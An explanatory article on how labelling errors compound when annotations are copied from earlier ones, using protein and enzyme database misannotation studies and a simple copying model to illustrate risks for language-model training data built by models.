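# How Errors Compound When Models Curate and Generate Their Own Training Data

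## How labels and training data come to be made from earlier ones

Machine learning systems learn from examples. People used to do nearly all the work of gathering these examples, deciding which to keep and, for many purposes, labeling them. Models now do a large share of this work. They sort web pages, grade answers and write text that developers use to train later models. One model's mistake can therefore end up in the next model's training data, where it looks like any other example.

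Molecular biologists have done something similar since the 1990s. Public databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, and nobody has studied most of these proteins in a laboratory. Software labels the unstudied proteins by copying descriptions from similar ones, and many of those descriptions are themselves copies. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1998 warning that software robots could "introduce and propagate mis-annotations". Several groups have since measured the errors, so the protein databases provide an unusually long record of the errors such a loop produces.

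### Proteins, enzymes and why so few are tested

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of text, typically a few hundred letters long. A database record pairs this string with other information, which usually includes the date of the record, the organism, and annotations of function (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*). An annotation is a label describing what the sequence is or does. The sequence normally comes from a measurement by a sequencing machine, but the annotation is an interpretation that reflects what biologists believed when a person or program attached it.

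Many of the best-studied annotations concern enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An Enzyme Commission (EC) number identifies the reaction in four parts, from broad to narrow. In EC 1.1.3.15, the first 1 marks enzymes that move electrons from one molecule to another; the second 1 narrows this to enzymes that take the electrons from an alcohol group; the 3 means that the electrons go to oxygen; and the 15 identifies one enzyme, S-2-hydroxyacid oxidase. A close relative that passes the electrons to a protein called cytochrome c has the number EC 1.1.2.3, so a label can be right in its first two parts and wrong in the third. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) explain in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* that enzymes that catalyse the same reaction get the same number however different their sequences, so a shared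 number does not imply a shared ancestry.

To find out what an enzyme does, a laboratory must obtain the gene, insert it into a host cell, get the cell to produce the protein in soluble form, and then test the protein on candidate substances one by one. Rembeza and Engqvist did this for 122 genes on a high-throughput platform. Only 65 of the proteins were soluble, so the other 57 were not tested. Even a negative result is ambiguous, because an inactive protein may have misfolded.

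Sequencing has no such bottleneck. Most unreviewed protein records come from genome data, "with no prospect of their function being experimentally established", according to *UniRule*, a 2020 paper on automatic annotation. Goudey and colleagues collected 10.6 million bacterial protein records with EC numbers, and had 11,400 records with EC numbers based on experiments to check them against.

### Annotation transfer

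Similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and often keep its function. Annotation transfer therefore gives a new sequence the label of a similar sequence already in the database. In the simplest version, a program aligns the new sequence with the old ones, counts the positions where the letters agree, and copies the label of the best match if the agreement passes a threshold. More refined versions compare the new sequence with a statistical profile of a protein family and then apply a rule such as "members of this family in bacteria get this name and this EC number".

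Goudey and colleagues point out that the procedure relies on the existing label being correct and on the program correctly identifying which old records are suitable sources for which new ones. Copying spreads any mistake in the old label, and it also makes a correct label false when the new protein differs at the few positions that carry out the chemistry. Often the new protein does belong to the broad family and only the narrow label is wrong, which biologists call overprediction. Copies also become outdated when a curator corrects the old record but the copies are not updated.

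A copying chain forms when a label is copied from a protein whose own label was copied. Proteins further along the chain can be less similar to the first one. Suppose a program copies a label only when two proteins agree at 60% or more of their positions. Protein A's label comes from a laboratory test. Protein B agrees with A at 60% of positions and takes its label. Protein C, sequenced later, agrees with B at 60% of positions and takes the label from B. If all three have the same length, C may agree with A at as few as 20% of positions, too few for the program to have copied the label directly from A. Programs usually calculate a confidence measure for each transfer, but Goudey and colleagues note that databases rarely store it, so C's label looks as reliable as A's.

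Pop and colleagues believe that such chains of copied labels, which they call "transitive annotation", are common because so few labels have been tested by experiment. By a count they cite, about 7,000 of the 214,000 proteins with unique EC annotations in UniProt, the main protein resource, had experimental support in 2017. That count doesn't measure the length of the chains, because the other labels could have been copied directly from tested proteins, in one step. Goudey and colleagues provide more direct evidence of chain length by comparing proteins with the nearest tested protein of the same EC number. In 19% of their bacterial records, some two million, the two matched at fewer than 35% of positions. A long chain could produce that difference, but so could a single copy between very different proteins.

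A misspelling gives more direct evidence of copying. Annotators put "putative" in front of a function they are guessing at, and an earlier study found 99 protein records with the word spelt "Putaitve". The proteins had structural and functional features in common, so the error was most likely typed once and then copied automatically to other records. Curators had corrected many of the early entries by the time Goudey and colleagues looked again in 2022, but the misspelling was still in 83 records in the GenBank database and 46 in RefSeq.

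### One sequence on its way through the databases

When a laboratory sequences the genome of a soil bacterium and deposits it in GenBank, the archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), it has usually already run an annotation program that took labels from earlier records. GenBank stores these labels unchanged. Its records belong to the original submitter and no third party can alter them, according to NCBI's *RefSeq Help* (2011). A biologist who notices a wrong label can ask the submitter to correct it, who may not do so. NCBI may also annotate the genome again with its own software and put the result in RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences that it owns and can correct.

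The bacterium's proteins may then enter the UniProt Knowledgebase, which an international consortium maintains in two parts. Automated systems write the annotations in TrEMBL, while expert curators read the literature and evaluate each entry in Swiss-Prot. In January 2026, TrEMBL had 202.6 million entries and Swiss-Prot had 574,627 (UniProt, 2026).

UniProt has since cut TrEMBL sharply. From the second release of 2026, the knowledgebase keeps mainly proteins from reference proteomes, the complete protein sets of one or a few representative genomes per species. Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues (2026) put the reduction at 43% in *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt*. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted about 141 million entries marked to stay in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*. The selection favours complete and representative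 genomes but does not test whether the labels are right. Swiss-Prot still makes up less than 0.5% of the total.

A Swiss-Prot entry summarises "experimentally verified, or computationally predicted" information that a curator has evaluated, according to the consortium's own description in *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024). Goudey and colleagues instead describe Swiss-Prot as requiring strong experimental evidence. In the November 2026 release, UniProt (2026) lists direct evidence at the protein level for 21.2% of entries, and 66.9% as "inferred from homology", meaning from similarity to other proteins. These figures concern only whether the protein exists. *BrEPS 2.0*, a 2017 paper on predicting enzyme function, warns that protein-level evidence in Swiss-Prot need not include any experiment on the function in the label.

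If our bacterial protein has an EC number, it may also end up in BRENDA, a database of enzymes. Curators extract BRENDA's core data by hand from the literature, and had covered 173,164 references at the last count (Hauenstein, Jeske and colleagues, 2025, *BRENDA in 2026*). The database also includes protein sequences and genome annotations from outside sources and prediction programs. *BrEPS 2.0* describes BRENDA as making its own annotations from experimental papers, which is true of the core but can hardly be true of the rest. When Rembeza and Engqvist downloaded everything listed under EC 1.1.3.15, they got 1,058 distinct sequences, of which 17 had been tested experimentally or reviewed by a curator. The other 1,041 most probably already had their EC number when BRENDA imported them.

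One deposit has now produced records in several places. Their labels all trace back to the annotation program's original match, although they look like independent confirmation. When the next laboratory annotates its own bacterium, its program searches these records along with others.

### How a language model's training set is built

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and its developers now need trillions of words of text to train it. Most of this text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save the pages. The developers strip out menus and formatting, remove duplicates, discard pages that are mostly repetition or in an unwanted language, and score the rest for quality. They add books, computer code and scientific papers. After training the model on all this text, they train it further on much smaller, more carefully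 assembled collections, such as questions with good answers or pairs of answers labeled to show which is better.

Earlier models can enter this process in three ways, and the errors they leave behind differ.

When a model labels data, it reads an existing item and attaches a judgment to it, such as "this page is educational" or "answer A is better than answer B", and a later model learns from that judgment. Labeling doesn't change the item, so errors take the form of wrong labels on genuine items, and anyone who doubts a label can check it against the item.

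Models also filter training data by scoring documents and excluding those below a cut-off. A faulty filter makes some subjects or kinds of writer scarce in the training set. Checking the remaining documents one by one will not reveal this, because the filter leaves their text unchanged. The evidence is in the discarded documents, which few people read.

Models also write training data. Developers may generate this text deliberately, or a crawler may collect it from the web, which contains more and more of it. There may be no genuine item to check a false statement against. The text may also be less varied than human writing, and repeated training on it can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over successive generations of models.

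In practice, the loops overlap. Developers may have a large model label a sample of web pages, train a small filter on those labels, and use the filter to select from billions of pages. Errors in the labels then affect which pages the filter selects.

Annotation transfer most resembles the labelling loop. The sequence comes from nature, its label is a judgment about it, and later judgments are based on that label. Simple transfer, however, copies a label from one particular record, which could be identified if someone had noted the source, whereas a trained model combines thousands of examples. Simple transfer therefore copies a wrong label intact, while in a model's training the correct examples may outweigh it. Biology is also acquiring the other two loops. Bateman and colleagues report that UniProt's curators already use machine learning to pick out papers worth reading, and that they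 were testing language models for drafting summaries. According to Pop and colleagues, the website of the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of protein structures, offers five times as many predicted structures as experimental ones.

### Random and systematic error

How much damage such a loop does depends a good deal on whether its errors are random or systematic. Random errors are independent of one another and have no consistent direction, while systematic errors are the same mistake repeated on similar items.

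If five labellers each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. More labellers would lower that figure further. But if four of the five copied their answers from the fifth, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more copyists would not help. Errors in training data behave in much the same way. Scattered mistakes pull the model in different directions and largely cancel, given enough examples, while the model learns a consistent mistake as it would any other pattern.

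Copying can turn a random error into a systematic one. The original mistake may have happened by chance, because a curator was tired or someone misread an assay. Once it has been copied into a hundred records, they are all wrong in the same way, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the error. Pop and colleagues describe a set of enzymes that databases and publications repeatedly mislabelled after someone in the 1990s misinterpreted the function of a related enzyme. The consequences lasted more than twenty years.

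The same paper argues that computational biology has made great progress with imperfect databases, and that errors seem to have done limited harm overall. This may be because the errors cancel out, because good data far outnumber them, or because careful scientists run follow-up experiments. The argument is reasonable for random errors, but errors with a common origin don't cancel out, and cancellation doesn't help a biologist who needs the label on one particular protein to be right. Follow-up experiments do catch systematic errors, but they are expensive, and Pop and colleagues concede that there have been few systematic attempts to count the errors.

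Biologists have tried three main remedies, each with a counterpart in machine learning. Provenance tracking records where a label or text came from. Trusted seed sets are small, checked collections used to spread labels or train models. Audit samples are records examined closely to estimate the error rate of the whole collection.

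## A calculation of how copied errors spread

Each copy can become the source of others, so it is hard to see how inherited and new mistakes combine over millions of copies.

In *Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (2002), Walter Gilks, Benjamin Audit and colleagues developed a probabilistic framework for following errors through a database and applied it to a simple database model. They were less concerned with single errors than with what they called chains of misannotation, in which one wrong label leads to another. On his research page, Audit calls the model dynamical, meaning that it follows the database over time, and gives as its main result that copying wrong annotations "leads to a systematic deterioration of database quality". In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), Gilks,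 Audit and colleagues applied the theory to databases arranged in levels and drew conclusions about the quality of each level. Twenty years later, Pop and colleagues wrote that transitive annotation had still received little theoretical or empirical study in computational biology.

### A simplified model

A simple algebraic model shows why quality falls and how fast. It is illustrative, much cruder than a real database, and separate from the model that Gilks and colleagues built.

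Suppose a database starts with a small set of proteins that laboratories have tested and labelled correctly, then grows one record at a time. Laboratories test a share *a* of the new proteins, again without error. Every other new protein takes its label from an existing record picked at random. The copy is always wrong if that record is wrong, and is wrong with probability ε, the fresh error rate, if that record is right.

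Let *e* be the share of all records that are wrong at a given moment. The next record is then wrong with probability

(1 − a) × [e + ε(1 − e)]

The *e* in the brackets stands for inherited errors and ε(1 − e) for fresh ones. When the database already holds N records, one more record moves *e* by 1/(N + 1) of the difference between this probability and *e* itself. Rearranging gives

change in e = k(e* − e) / (N + 1)

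where k = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − ε) and e* = (1 − a)ε / k. The error rate therefore climbs as long as it is below e*, its long-run level, and stops climbing there. If the database has grown by a factor G, the remaining distance to e* is G to the power −k times the original distance.

If the fresh error rate is 5%, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and laboratories test 1% of new proteins, then k is 0.0595 and the long-run error rate is about 83%. We can see why the long-run rate is so high by tracing a label back through its sources. Each record was either tested in a laboratory, which ends the search, or copied from another record, which may have introduced a mistake. The label is right only if we reach a test before we reach a mistake. Tests occur at 1% of records and fresh mistakes at about 5%, so we usually reach a mistake first.

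The database approaches this level very slowly, however, as these error rates show:

| Growth since the error-free start | Random copying, 1% tested | Random copying, 10% tested | Copying only from tested records, 1% tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| 100 times | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 28% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| Long-run level | 83% | 31% | 5% |

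With 1% of records tested, each doubling of the database closes only about 4% of the remaining gap to the long-run error rate. A database that began with 1,000 tested proteins would need about 115 million records to get halfway to that rate, which is more than half the size of TrEMBL in January 2026. The rise is slow because the copying chains lengthen slowly. The average record is 2.3 copies away from a laboratory test after tenfold growth and 6.6 after thousandfold growth, compared with 99 in the long run.

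The long-run level is therefore a poor forecast for any actual database. It also depends heavily on *a*, which nobody knows well. The 2017 count of experimentally supported enzyme labels that Pop and colleagues cite would put *a* at about 3% and the long-run level at 60%. Goudey and colleagues had roughly one experimentally labelled record for every thousand bacterial records in their collection, which would put the level at 98%. Both shares describe existing records, whereas *a* refers to new ones, so they are rough guides at best. But after thousandfold growth, the two values of *a* give similar error rates, 26% and 29%. Over any realistic period, the fresh error rate and the amount of growth matter much more than the share of new proteins that laboratories test, if copying programs pick their sources at random.

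The newest records are also wrong more often than the database as a whole, because their chains are longer. With 1% tested, about 31% of new records are wrong after thousandfold growth, compared with 28% of all records. After tenfold growth, the figures are 15% and 11%. An estimate of the database's error rate based only on recent entries will therefore be too high, and one based on old, well-known entries will be too low.

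### Copying only from tested records

If every copy instead comes directly from a tested record, a copied label can't inherit a mistake. A new record is then wrong with probability (1 − a)ε, just under 5%, however large the database becomes. The fresh error rate and the number of laboratory tests are the same as before, so the difference between 5% and 83% comes entirely from letting copies serve as sources.

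Taking only some of the copies from tested records also lowers the long-run level substantially. If a share *s* of the copies come from tested records and the rest from records picked at random, k becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s)(1 − ε) and the formula for the long-run level is otherwise unchanged. With 1% of records tested, the long-run level falls from 83% to 20% if one copy in five comes from a tested record, and to 9% if half do.

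Dividing a database into levels has a similar effect. Suppose the first level copies only from tested records, the second only from the first, and so on. About 5% of labels are wrong in the first level, 10% in the second, 14% in the third and 40% in the tenth. These rates stay the same as the database grows, because a record's level determines how many times its label has been copied. This is the simplest possible hierarchy, but it suggests why it is worth calculating each level's quality separately, as Gilks and colleagues did.

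Direct copying has a drawback that the model leaves out. Many proteins have no close relative that anyone has tested, so a program limited to tested records must either leave them unlabelled or copy from proteins with much less similar sequences, which makes mistakes more likely. If direct copying raised the fresh error rate from 5% to 28%, it would do no better than random copying does after thousandfold growth. It would still do far better in the long run, but that might reasonably not matter to a biologist using the database today. Developers of machine learning systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to train each new labelling model on people's labels or on the previous model's.

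### When a second mistake undoes the first

A second mistake can restore the right label by accident, but the model assumes that a wrong label stays wrong however often programs copy it. Mathematicians have studied the extreme case, in which there are only two possible labels and every mistake switches one for the other. *Broadcasting on random recursive trees* (2020), by Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, uses almost the same copying rule as the model above. Each new item gets the label of an existing item chosen at random, and that label is switched with a fixed probability. The paper examines how well one can recover the first label, for example by a majority vote of all the labels.

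With only two labels, a second mistake restores the correct one, so 1 − ε in the formula for k becomes 1 − 2ε. With 1% tested, the long-run error rate falls from 83% to 45%. After thousandfold growth the error rate is 24% instead of 28%, so this cancellation makes little difference until errors are common. The effect also shrinks quickly as the number of labels increases. With 100 labels and mistakes spread evenly among them, the long-run error rate is 82.5%. Enzymes probably fall between these cases. There are thousands of EC numbers, but a program is much more likely to confuse an oxidase with a closely related enzyme than with an unrelated one, and another mistake can reverse that kind of error.

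In the two-label case, the error rate also depends on luck. Addario-Berry and colleagues describe the number of items that carry the original label as the number of black balls in a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of black and white balls, puts it back and adds another, usually of the same colour but occasionally of the opposite one. Early draws have lasting effects. Suppose a database has ten records, one of them wrong, and then grows indefinitely by copying, with no tests and no new errors. On average, 10% of its records will be wrong. But the chance that more than 20% end up wrong is about 13%, and the chance that fewer than 5% do is about 37%, depending on how often programs happen to copy the bad record early on. The error rates in the table are also averages, so the rate in a single database can differ from them.

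### Some records are copied more than others

Annotation programs copy from the best-matching record rather than a random one, and some records are the best match for a great many new proteins. *Broadcasting on Random Trees* (2026) analyses the same copying process under several rules for choosing the source, including preferential rules, under which items that already have many copies are more likely to be copied again.

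In the simplified model, suppose a record's chance of being the next source is proportional to one plus the number of copies already taken from it. With 1% of records tested, the long-run error rate is still 83%, but the database approaches it at about half the speed. After thousandfold growth, the error rate is 19% instead of 28%. Errors build up more slowly because popular records tend to be old and close to a laboratory test, which makes chains of copies shorter. But if a wrong record becomes popular before anybody notices the mistake, it does far more harm than a typical record could.

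Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found the misspelling "Putaitve" in 99 protein records. They sorted 62 of the 99 proteins into eight families of similar sequences, and six of the eight families originated from a single genome project. So much of the copying may have happened inside one project, perhaps in one run of its software, and much less between laboratories over the years. A model in which every record is equally likely to be the next source doesn't account for such clusters.

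### Corrections

Curators also fix records, and the formula can include this. Suppose that for every ten records added, a curator rechecks one random record and corrects it if it is wrong. That adds 0.1 to k in the denominator of e*. If laboratories test 1% of new proteins, the long-run error rate falls from 83% to 31%, the same as if they tested 10% without rechecking. After thousandfold growth, the error rate is 21% instead of 28%. Rechecking is probably cheaper than testing, at least where somebody has already published the relevant experiment, but one recheck for every ten additions would be a huge task for a database with hundreds of millions of entries.

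This calculation assumes that a correction fixes one record but not its copies. A correction that also fixed every copy would help much more, especially near the start of a long chain, but not all corrections reach every copy.

Promponas and colleagues traced a typical case. In May 2010, a database released an entry for a protein from the fungus *Metarhizium acridum* that described two proteins fused into one: Nup75, which forms part of the pores in the cell nucleus, and an enzyme called aconitase. Promponas and colleagues found no sign of the fusion in data on which genes the fungus uses, and attributed it to faulty assembly of the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more fungal proteins entered the databases labeled as aconitases, though they are relatives of Nup75 and don't resemble aconitases at all. Presumably a program matched them to the Nup75 half of the 2010 entry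 and copied the name of the other half. Correcting that entry now would leave the four later records wrong, and their labels could still be copied to proteins from the next fungal genome.

Promponas and colleagues propose blacklisting such entries so that automatic programs can't copy from them. Unlike correcting an archive record, blacklisting doesn't require the submitter's cooperation. It stops new inherited errors from that source but doesn't repair old ones. It also works only for mistakes that someone has found, and if the blacklist omits the existing copies, the errors continue to spread from them.

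### Unequal rates of fresh error

The fungal case also shows that some proteins are riskier to label than others. Programs have more ways to copy the wrong name when a protein has several parts, or when members of its family look alike but catalyse different reactions. Suppose the fresh error rate is 1% in half of all protein families and 9% in the other half, so the average is still 5%, and programs copy only within a family. With 1% tested, after thousandfold growth, about 6% of labels are wrong in the easy families and 45% in the difficult ones. The overall rate is about 25%, close to the 28% of the uniform model. A single error rate for a whole database can therefore be roughly right but of little use to someone who works on one family.

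Laboratory tests can also produce wrong labels. Pop and colleagues mention a receptor protein whose wrong label came from a misinterpreted experiment and then spread through the databases. If 5% of tests gave wrong labels, both in the starting set and afterwards, the long-run error rate would rise only from 83% to 84%. The error rate after thousandfold growth would rise from 28% to 32%, mainly because the mistakes in the starting set have had the longest time to spread.

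The most important assumption is probably that ε, the fresh error rate, stays constant. As a database grows, a new protein is likely to find a closer match, and copying a label between close relatives is less likely to introduce an error. If ε starts at 5% and halves with every tenfold growth, the database's error rate would never exceed about 15%, even if laboratories stopped testing proteins altogether. With a constant ε and no tests, it would eventually approach 100%. But ε could also rise if sequencing moved on to organisms unlike any that biologists have studied, or if programs began to assign more specific labels than the evidence supports. Only measurements of real databases at different dates can show how ε has changed.

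## Measured error growth in enzyme databases

Enzymes suit such measurements because a label that names a specific reaction can be checked. Two studies have done this in detail. The first compared thousands of labels with existing knowledge of 37 enzyme families, and the second tested one enzyme class in the laboratory. Both counted wrong labels regardless of cause, so they did not measure the fresh error rate directly, and the role of copying has to be inferred from the counts.

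### Thirty-seven families and four tests

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) tested whether proteins have the enzymatic functions that databases assign to them. As a gold standard, a set of cases known well enough to grade others against, they chose 37 enzyme families from the hand-curated Structure-Function Linkage Database. Experiments had shown which amino acids each family needs for its reaction, and all but two of the families had at least one crystal structure.

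In this study, a family is a group of related proteins that catalyse the same reaction by the same mechanism. The 37 families belong to six superfamilies. The proteins in a superfamily have a common ancestor and still share some of their chemistry, but each family catalyses a different reaction.

In February 2006 the group downloaded four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, NCBI's large "non-redundant" protein collection (NR), and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. They searched for the names and synonyms of the 37 functions and read every label they found. They excluded labels containing words such as "family", "-like" or "similar to", which may describe only a resemblance. They kept labels containing "putative" or "probable" but disregarded those words, so they counted "putative mandelate racemase" as a claim that the protein was a mandelate racemase. This is slightly unfair to annotators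 who meant such words as a serious warning, although the words have no agreed meaning.

That left 7,255 sequences, which went through four tests in order. A sequence that failed any of them counted as misannotated.

| Test | Question | A sequence that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it resemble the superfamily? | A soybean "glyoxalase I" that experiments had shown to be a glutathione transferase |
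| 2 | Does it resemble the family named in the label? | A "mandelate racemase" that resembles a different family |
| 3 | Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs? | A "dehalogenase" with arginine in place of an essential aspartate |
| 4 | Does it resemble the family closely enough? | A "galactonate dehydratase" with a score of 127, against a cutoff of 844 |

The resemblance tests used hidden Markov models, statistical profiles that score a sequence by how well it matches the amino acids usual at each position in a family. The cutoff in the fourth test was the lowest score of any known member. A genuine member that scored lower would therefore fail, which could exaggerate the error rate. Schnoes and colleagues repeated the NR analysis with two more lenient cutoffs. The rates fell somewhat, but in most families most of the rejected sequences were still rejected.

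They also looked for published experiments that contradicted their verdicts, and found contradictions for only six of 1,155 rejected sequences. This is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, since presumably nobody had tested most of those proteins. A blinded comparison was more informative. Experiments that appeared after the initial analysis covered 27 of the sequences, from 12 of the families, and the four tests had classified 26 of them correctly. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 81%, which would cast doubt on the study's low error rates but hardly on its highest ones.

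### Error rates and the main kind of error

Schnoes and colleagues estimated average error rates of 5% to 63% for the six superfamilies in the three databases that relied mainly on software. The terpene cyclases had the lowest rates, at 5% in NR, 8% in TrEMBL and 3% in KEGG, which is slightly below that range. The rates in NR, TrEMBL and KEGG were 24%, 22% and 22% respectively for the enolase superfamily, and above 60% for the haloacid dehalogenase superfamily. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors in four of the six superfamilies. The other three databases contain many of the same sequences with the same labels, so the close agreement between their rates isn't independent confirmation. Their rates still differed for the crotonase superfamily, at 12% in NR, 32% in TrEMBL and 46% in KEGG.

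Individual families varied much more. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. Later authors often repeat this figure, sometimes loosely. Pop and colleagues, for example, write of misannotation affecting up to 80% of some superfamilies, though no superfamily averaged more than 63%. Schnoes and colleagues found that neither the size of a family nor the variety of its sequences predicted which families had high error rates.

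The type of error was more consistent. About 85% of the wrong labels in NR were overpredictions, in which the sequence failed the second or fourth test. These sequences belonged to the right superfamily but had the wrong family's name.

De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, explain why this mistake is so common. New enzymes often evolve after the gene for an old one is duplicated. The two copies then accumulate different mutations, and changing a few amino acids can alter which substance the enzyme binds or which reaction it catalyzes. A program that measures overall similarity will still give both proteins the same label.

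The term "overprediction" often understates the error, because a biologist who looks up an overpredicted protein reads the name of a reaction that it probably doesn't catalyse. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows. If a sequence clearly belongs to the enolase superfamily but its family is uncertain, the label should stop at the superfamily. They admit that this would leave many proteins with only a general description. They also suggest setting a separate similarity threshold for each family, since a match that is close enough in one may be much too distant in another.

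### Twelve records labelled "mandelate racemase"

For example, one record in NR was mislabeled "MANDELATE RACEMASE", an enzyme that converts mandelate, a small organic acid, between its two mirror-image forms. The sequence didn't match the profile of that family at all. It matched the profile of fuconate dehydratase, which removes water from an acid related to the sugar fucose, and it had all the amino acids needed for that reaction. Both enzymes belong to the enolase superfamily and begin their reactions by removing a hydrogen next to the acid group.

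Schnoes and colleagues also drew a network in which lines join similar sequences. The record appeared among the fuconate dehydratases, far from the two mandelate racemases that laboratories had tested. The researchers had not tested this protein themselves, so the new label is also a prediction, but it is much better supported than the old one.

They then searched NR for close relatives. Eleven other sequences matched the record so closely that the expected number of equally good chance matches was 10⁻¹⁵⁰ or less, and all eleven had the label "mandelate racemase". Schnoes and colleagues call this a likely case of error propagation, and it probably is. But a program might instead have compared each of the twelve proteins separately with a genuine mandelate racemase and made the same mistake each time. Correcting the first record early would have protected the other eleven only if their labels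 were copied from it.

Pfam, a database of protein domains (parts that recur in many proteins), has two entries named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme". The domains occur throughout the enolase superfamily, and the name mentions two of its members. Some records in NR, TrEMBL and KEGG used the name to describe the whole protein, as if one enzyme performed both reactions, though no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues didn't count these records as errors because their protocol didn't cover them. Some of the plain "mandelate racemase" labels may have started as a shortened form of the same name, though that is a guess.

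In NR, 90% of the mandelate racemase labels were wrong, the highest rate in the superfamily, while none of the fuconate dehydratase labels were. The study assessed the labels that proteins had, so a fuconate dehydratase mislabeled as a mandelate racemase would count as a mandelate racemase error. A family can therefore have an error rate of zero even if most of its members are labeled as something else.

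### The rise from 1993 to 2005

Schnoes and colleagues next sorted the NR sequences by the year they were deposited. Almost none of the 1993 deposits were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. These are shares of each year's deposits, so the error rate for the whole collection was lower than 40%. The group had expected better methods and more data to improve the labels.

We would expect the error rate to rise if programs were copying labels from a growing stock of copies. In the simplified copying model, a hard family with a fresh error rate of 9% ends up with about 45% of its labels wrong after thousandfold growth, and the error rate among its newest records is even higher. The measured rise is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because the same rise could occur without any copying chains.

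In 1993, people who deposited an enzyme's sequence had usually been studying that enzyme. The first complete genome of a bacterium appeared in 1995, and genome projects soon began to deposit thousands of sequences that nobody had studied. If programs had labelled all of these sequences by copying directly from tested proteins, and had got 40% of the labels wrong, the yearly error rate would have climbed from almost nothing to nearly 40% as genome projects came to supply most new sequences. None of those errors would have been inherited, so we can't use the yearly counts alone to tell whether errors compounded.

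For more direct evidence, the group built a similarity network of all the NR sequences in the study and examined how it grew year by year. In several places a single mislabelled protein appeared early, and similar proteins with the same wrong label joined it later. Schnoes and colleagues offer copying as "a possible interpretation" of these clusters. As with the twelve racemases, a program that repeatedly mislabelled the same kind of protein would produce much the same pattern. NR records contain too little information to trace a label to its source, so the group couldn't establish whether most errors came from matches that were too distant. The group inferred propagation from similarity and timing and did not observe it directly.

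The families were also unusually hard to label. Each superfamily contains several families with different reactions, which is when copying from the nearest match goes wrong. Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying their rates to whole databases. Earlier work had given lower figures. One study they cite compared the labels that three groups had given to the same small bacterial genome and concluded that at least 8% were wrong. That method covers both easy and hard proteins but misses every error that all the groups share, so it gives only a minimum. The error rate for a typical protein in 2005 was probably between 8% and 40%.

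### One enzyme class in the laboratory

Rembeza and Engqvist limited their study to one enzyme class so that they could test proteins directly. They chose EC 1.1.3.15, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, because the class is medium-sized and easy to assay. These enzymes act on small acids such as glycolate and lactate.

The class looked suspicious before anyone ran an experiment. In 2017, over 90% of its 1,058 distinct sequences came from bacteria, but 14 of the 17 that had been tested or reviewed came from eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and fungi. Four-fifths of the sequences matched the nearest of those 17 at fewer than 25% of positions. All the characterised enzymes in the class have a domain that binds a helper molecule called FMN, but only about 230 of the 1,058 sequences had it.

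Rembeza and Engqvist chose 122 genes to cover as much of this variety as possible. They tested each of the 65 soluble proteins with six acids and looked for hydrogen peroxide, which an oxidase produces when it passes electrons to oxygen.

Of the 65 proteins, 24 had the expected domain, and 14 of those were active. Seven amino acids are thought to be essential for the reaction. Twelve of the 14 active proteins had all seven, while eight of the ten inactive ones lacked at least one. The other two inactive proteins had no obvious defect. Rembeza and Engqvist didn't check whether the proteins had folded correctly, and these two are the most likely to have misfolded.

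The other 41 proteins lacked the domain. Six oxidised only one of the acids, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, though genuine members of the class accept a wide range. Another 29, from groups with still other domains, were inactive or had no consistent preference. Rembeza and Engqvist managed to purify 22 of these 29 and tested them on other reactions. One acted on glycerol-3-phosphate, one on D-lactate and one on D-2-hydroxyglutarate. Three more gave a signal only in the very sensitive peroxide assay.

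There is positive evidence of a different function for about a dozen of the 41 proteins. The estimate that at least 78% of the class is misannotated comes instead from the share of sequences that lack the FMN-binding domain. This calculation doesn't treat inactive proteins as mislabelled, so misfolding affects it less than one might fear. It does assume that no protein without the domain catalyses the reaction, although unrelated proteins sometimes evolve the same ability. The 41 proteins showed no consistent sign of the expected activity, which supports the assumption, but any that misfolded couldn't have shown that activity.

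The 78% figure may also be too low. Among the 230 sequences with the domain, six have an extra part typical of enzymes that pass electrons to cytochrome c, and 50 have a long loop typical of two other related classes. If all 56 belong to other classes, the rate is about 84%.

In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues mostly found proteins that were in the right superfamily but had the wrong family's name. According to Rembeza and Engqvist, only 3% of all the sequences in that study had no resemblance to the superfamily. In EC 1.1.3.15, this lack of resemblance was the main problem. Overprediction therefore can't explain all the errors, and even a general label such as "member of the FMN-dependent family" would have been wrong for most of this class.

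### Where the oxidase label may have come from

Rembeza and Engqvist suggest two original mistakes, while stressing that they can only speculate about how the labels spread.

The first concerns L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase. Its discoverers described it as an oxidase, and it received the number EC 1.1.3.15, but it is a dehydrogenase, which passes electrons to something other than oxygen. Similar proteins may then have inherited the number, including some that act on glycerol-3-phosphate instead.

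The second involves an *E. coli* protein that biologists first believed was a glycolate oxidase, which then had its own number, EC 1.1.3.1. That class was later merged into EC 1.1.3.15. As a result, relatives of the protein, including enzymes that act on D-lactate and D-2-hydroxyglutarate, may have ended up in EC 1.1.3.15. If so, the merger moved an old mistake into another class.

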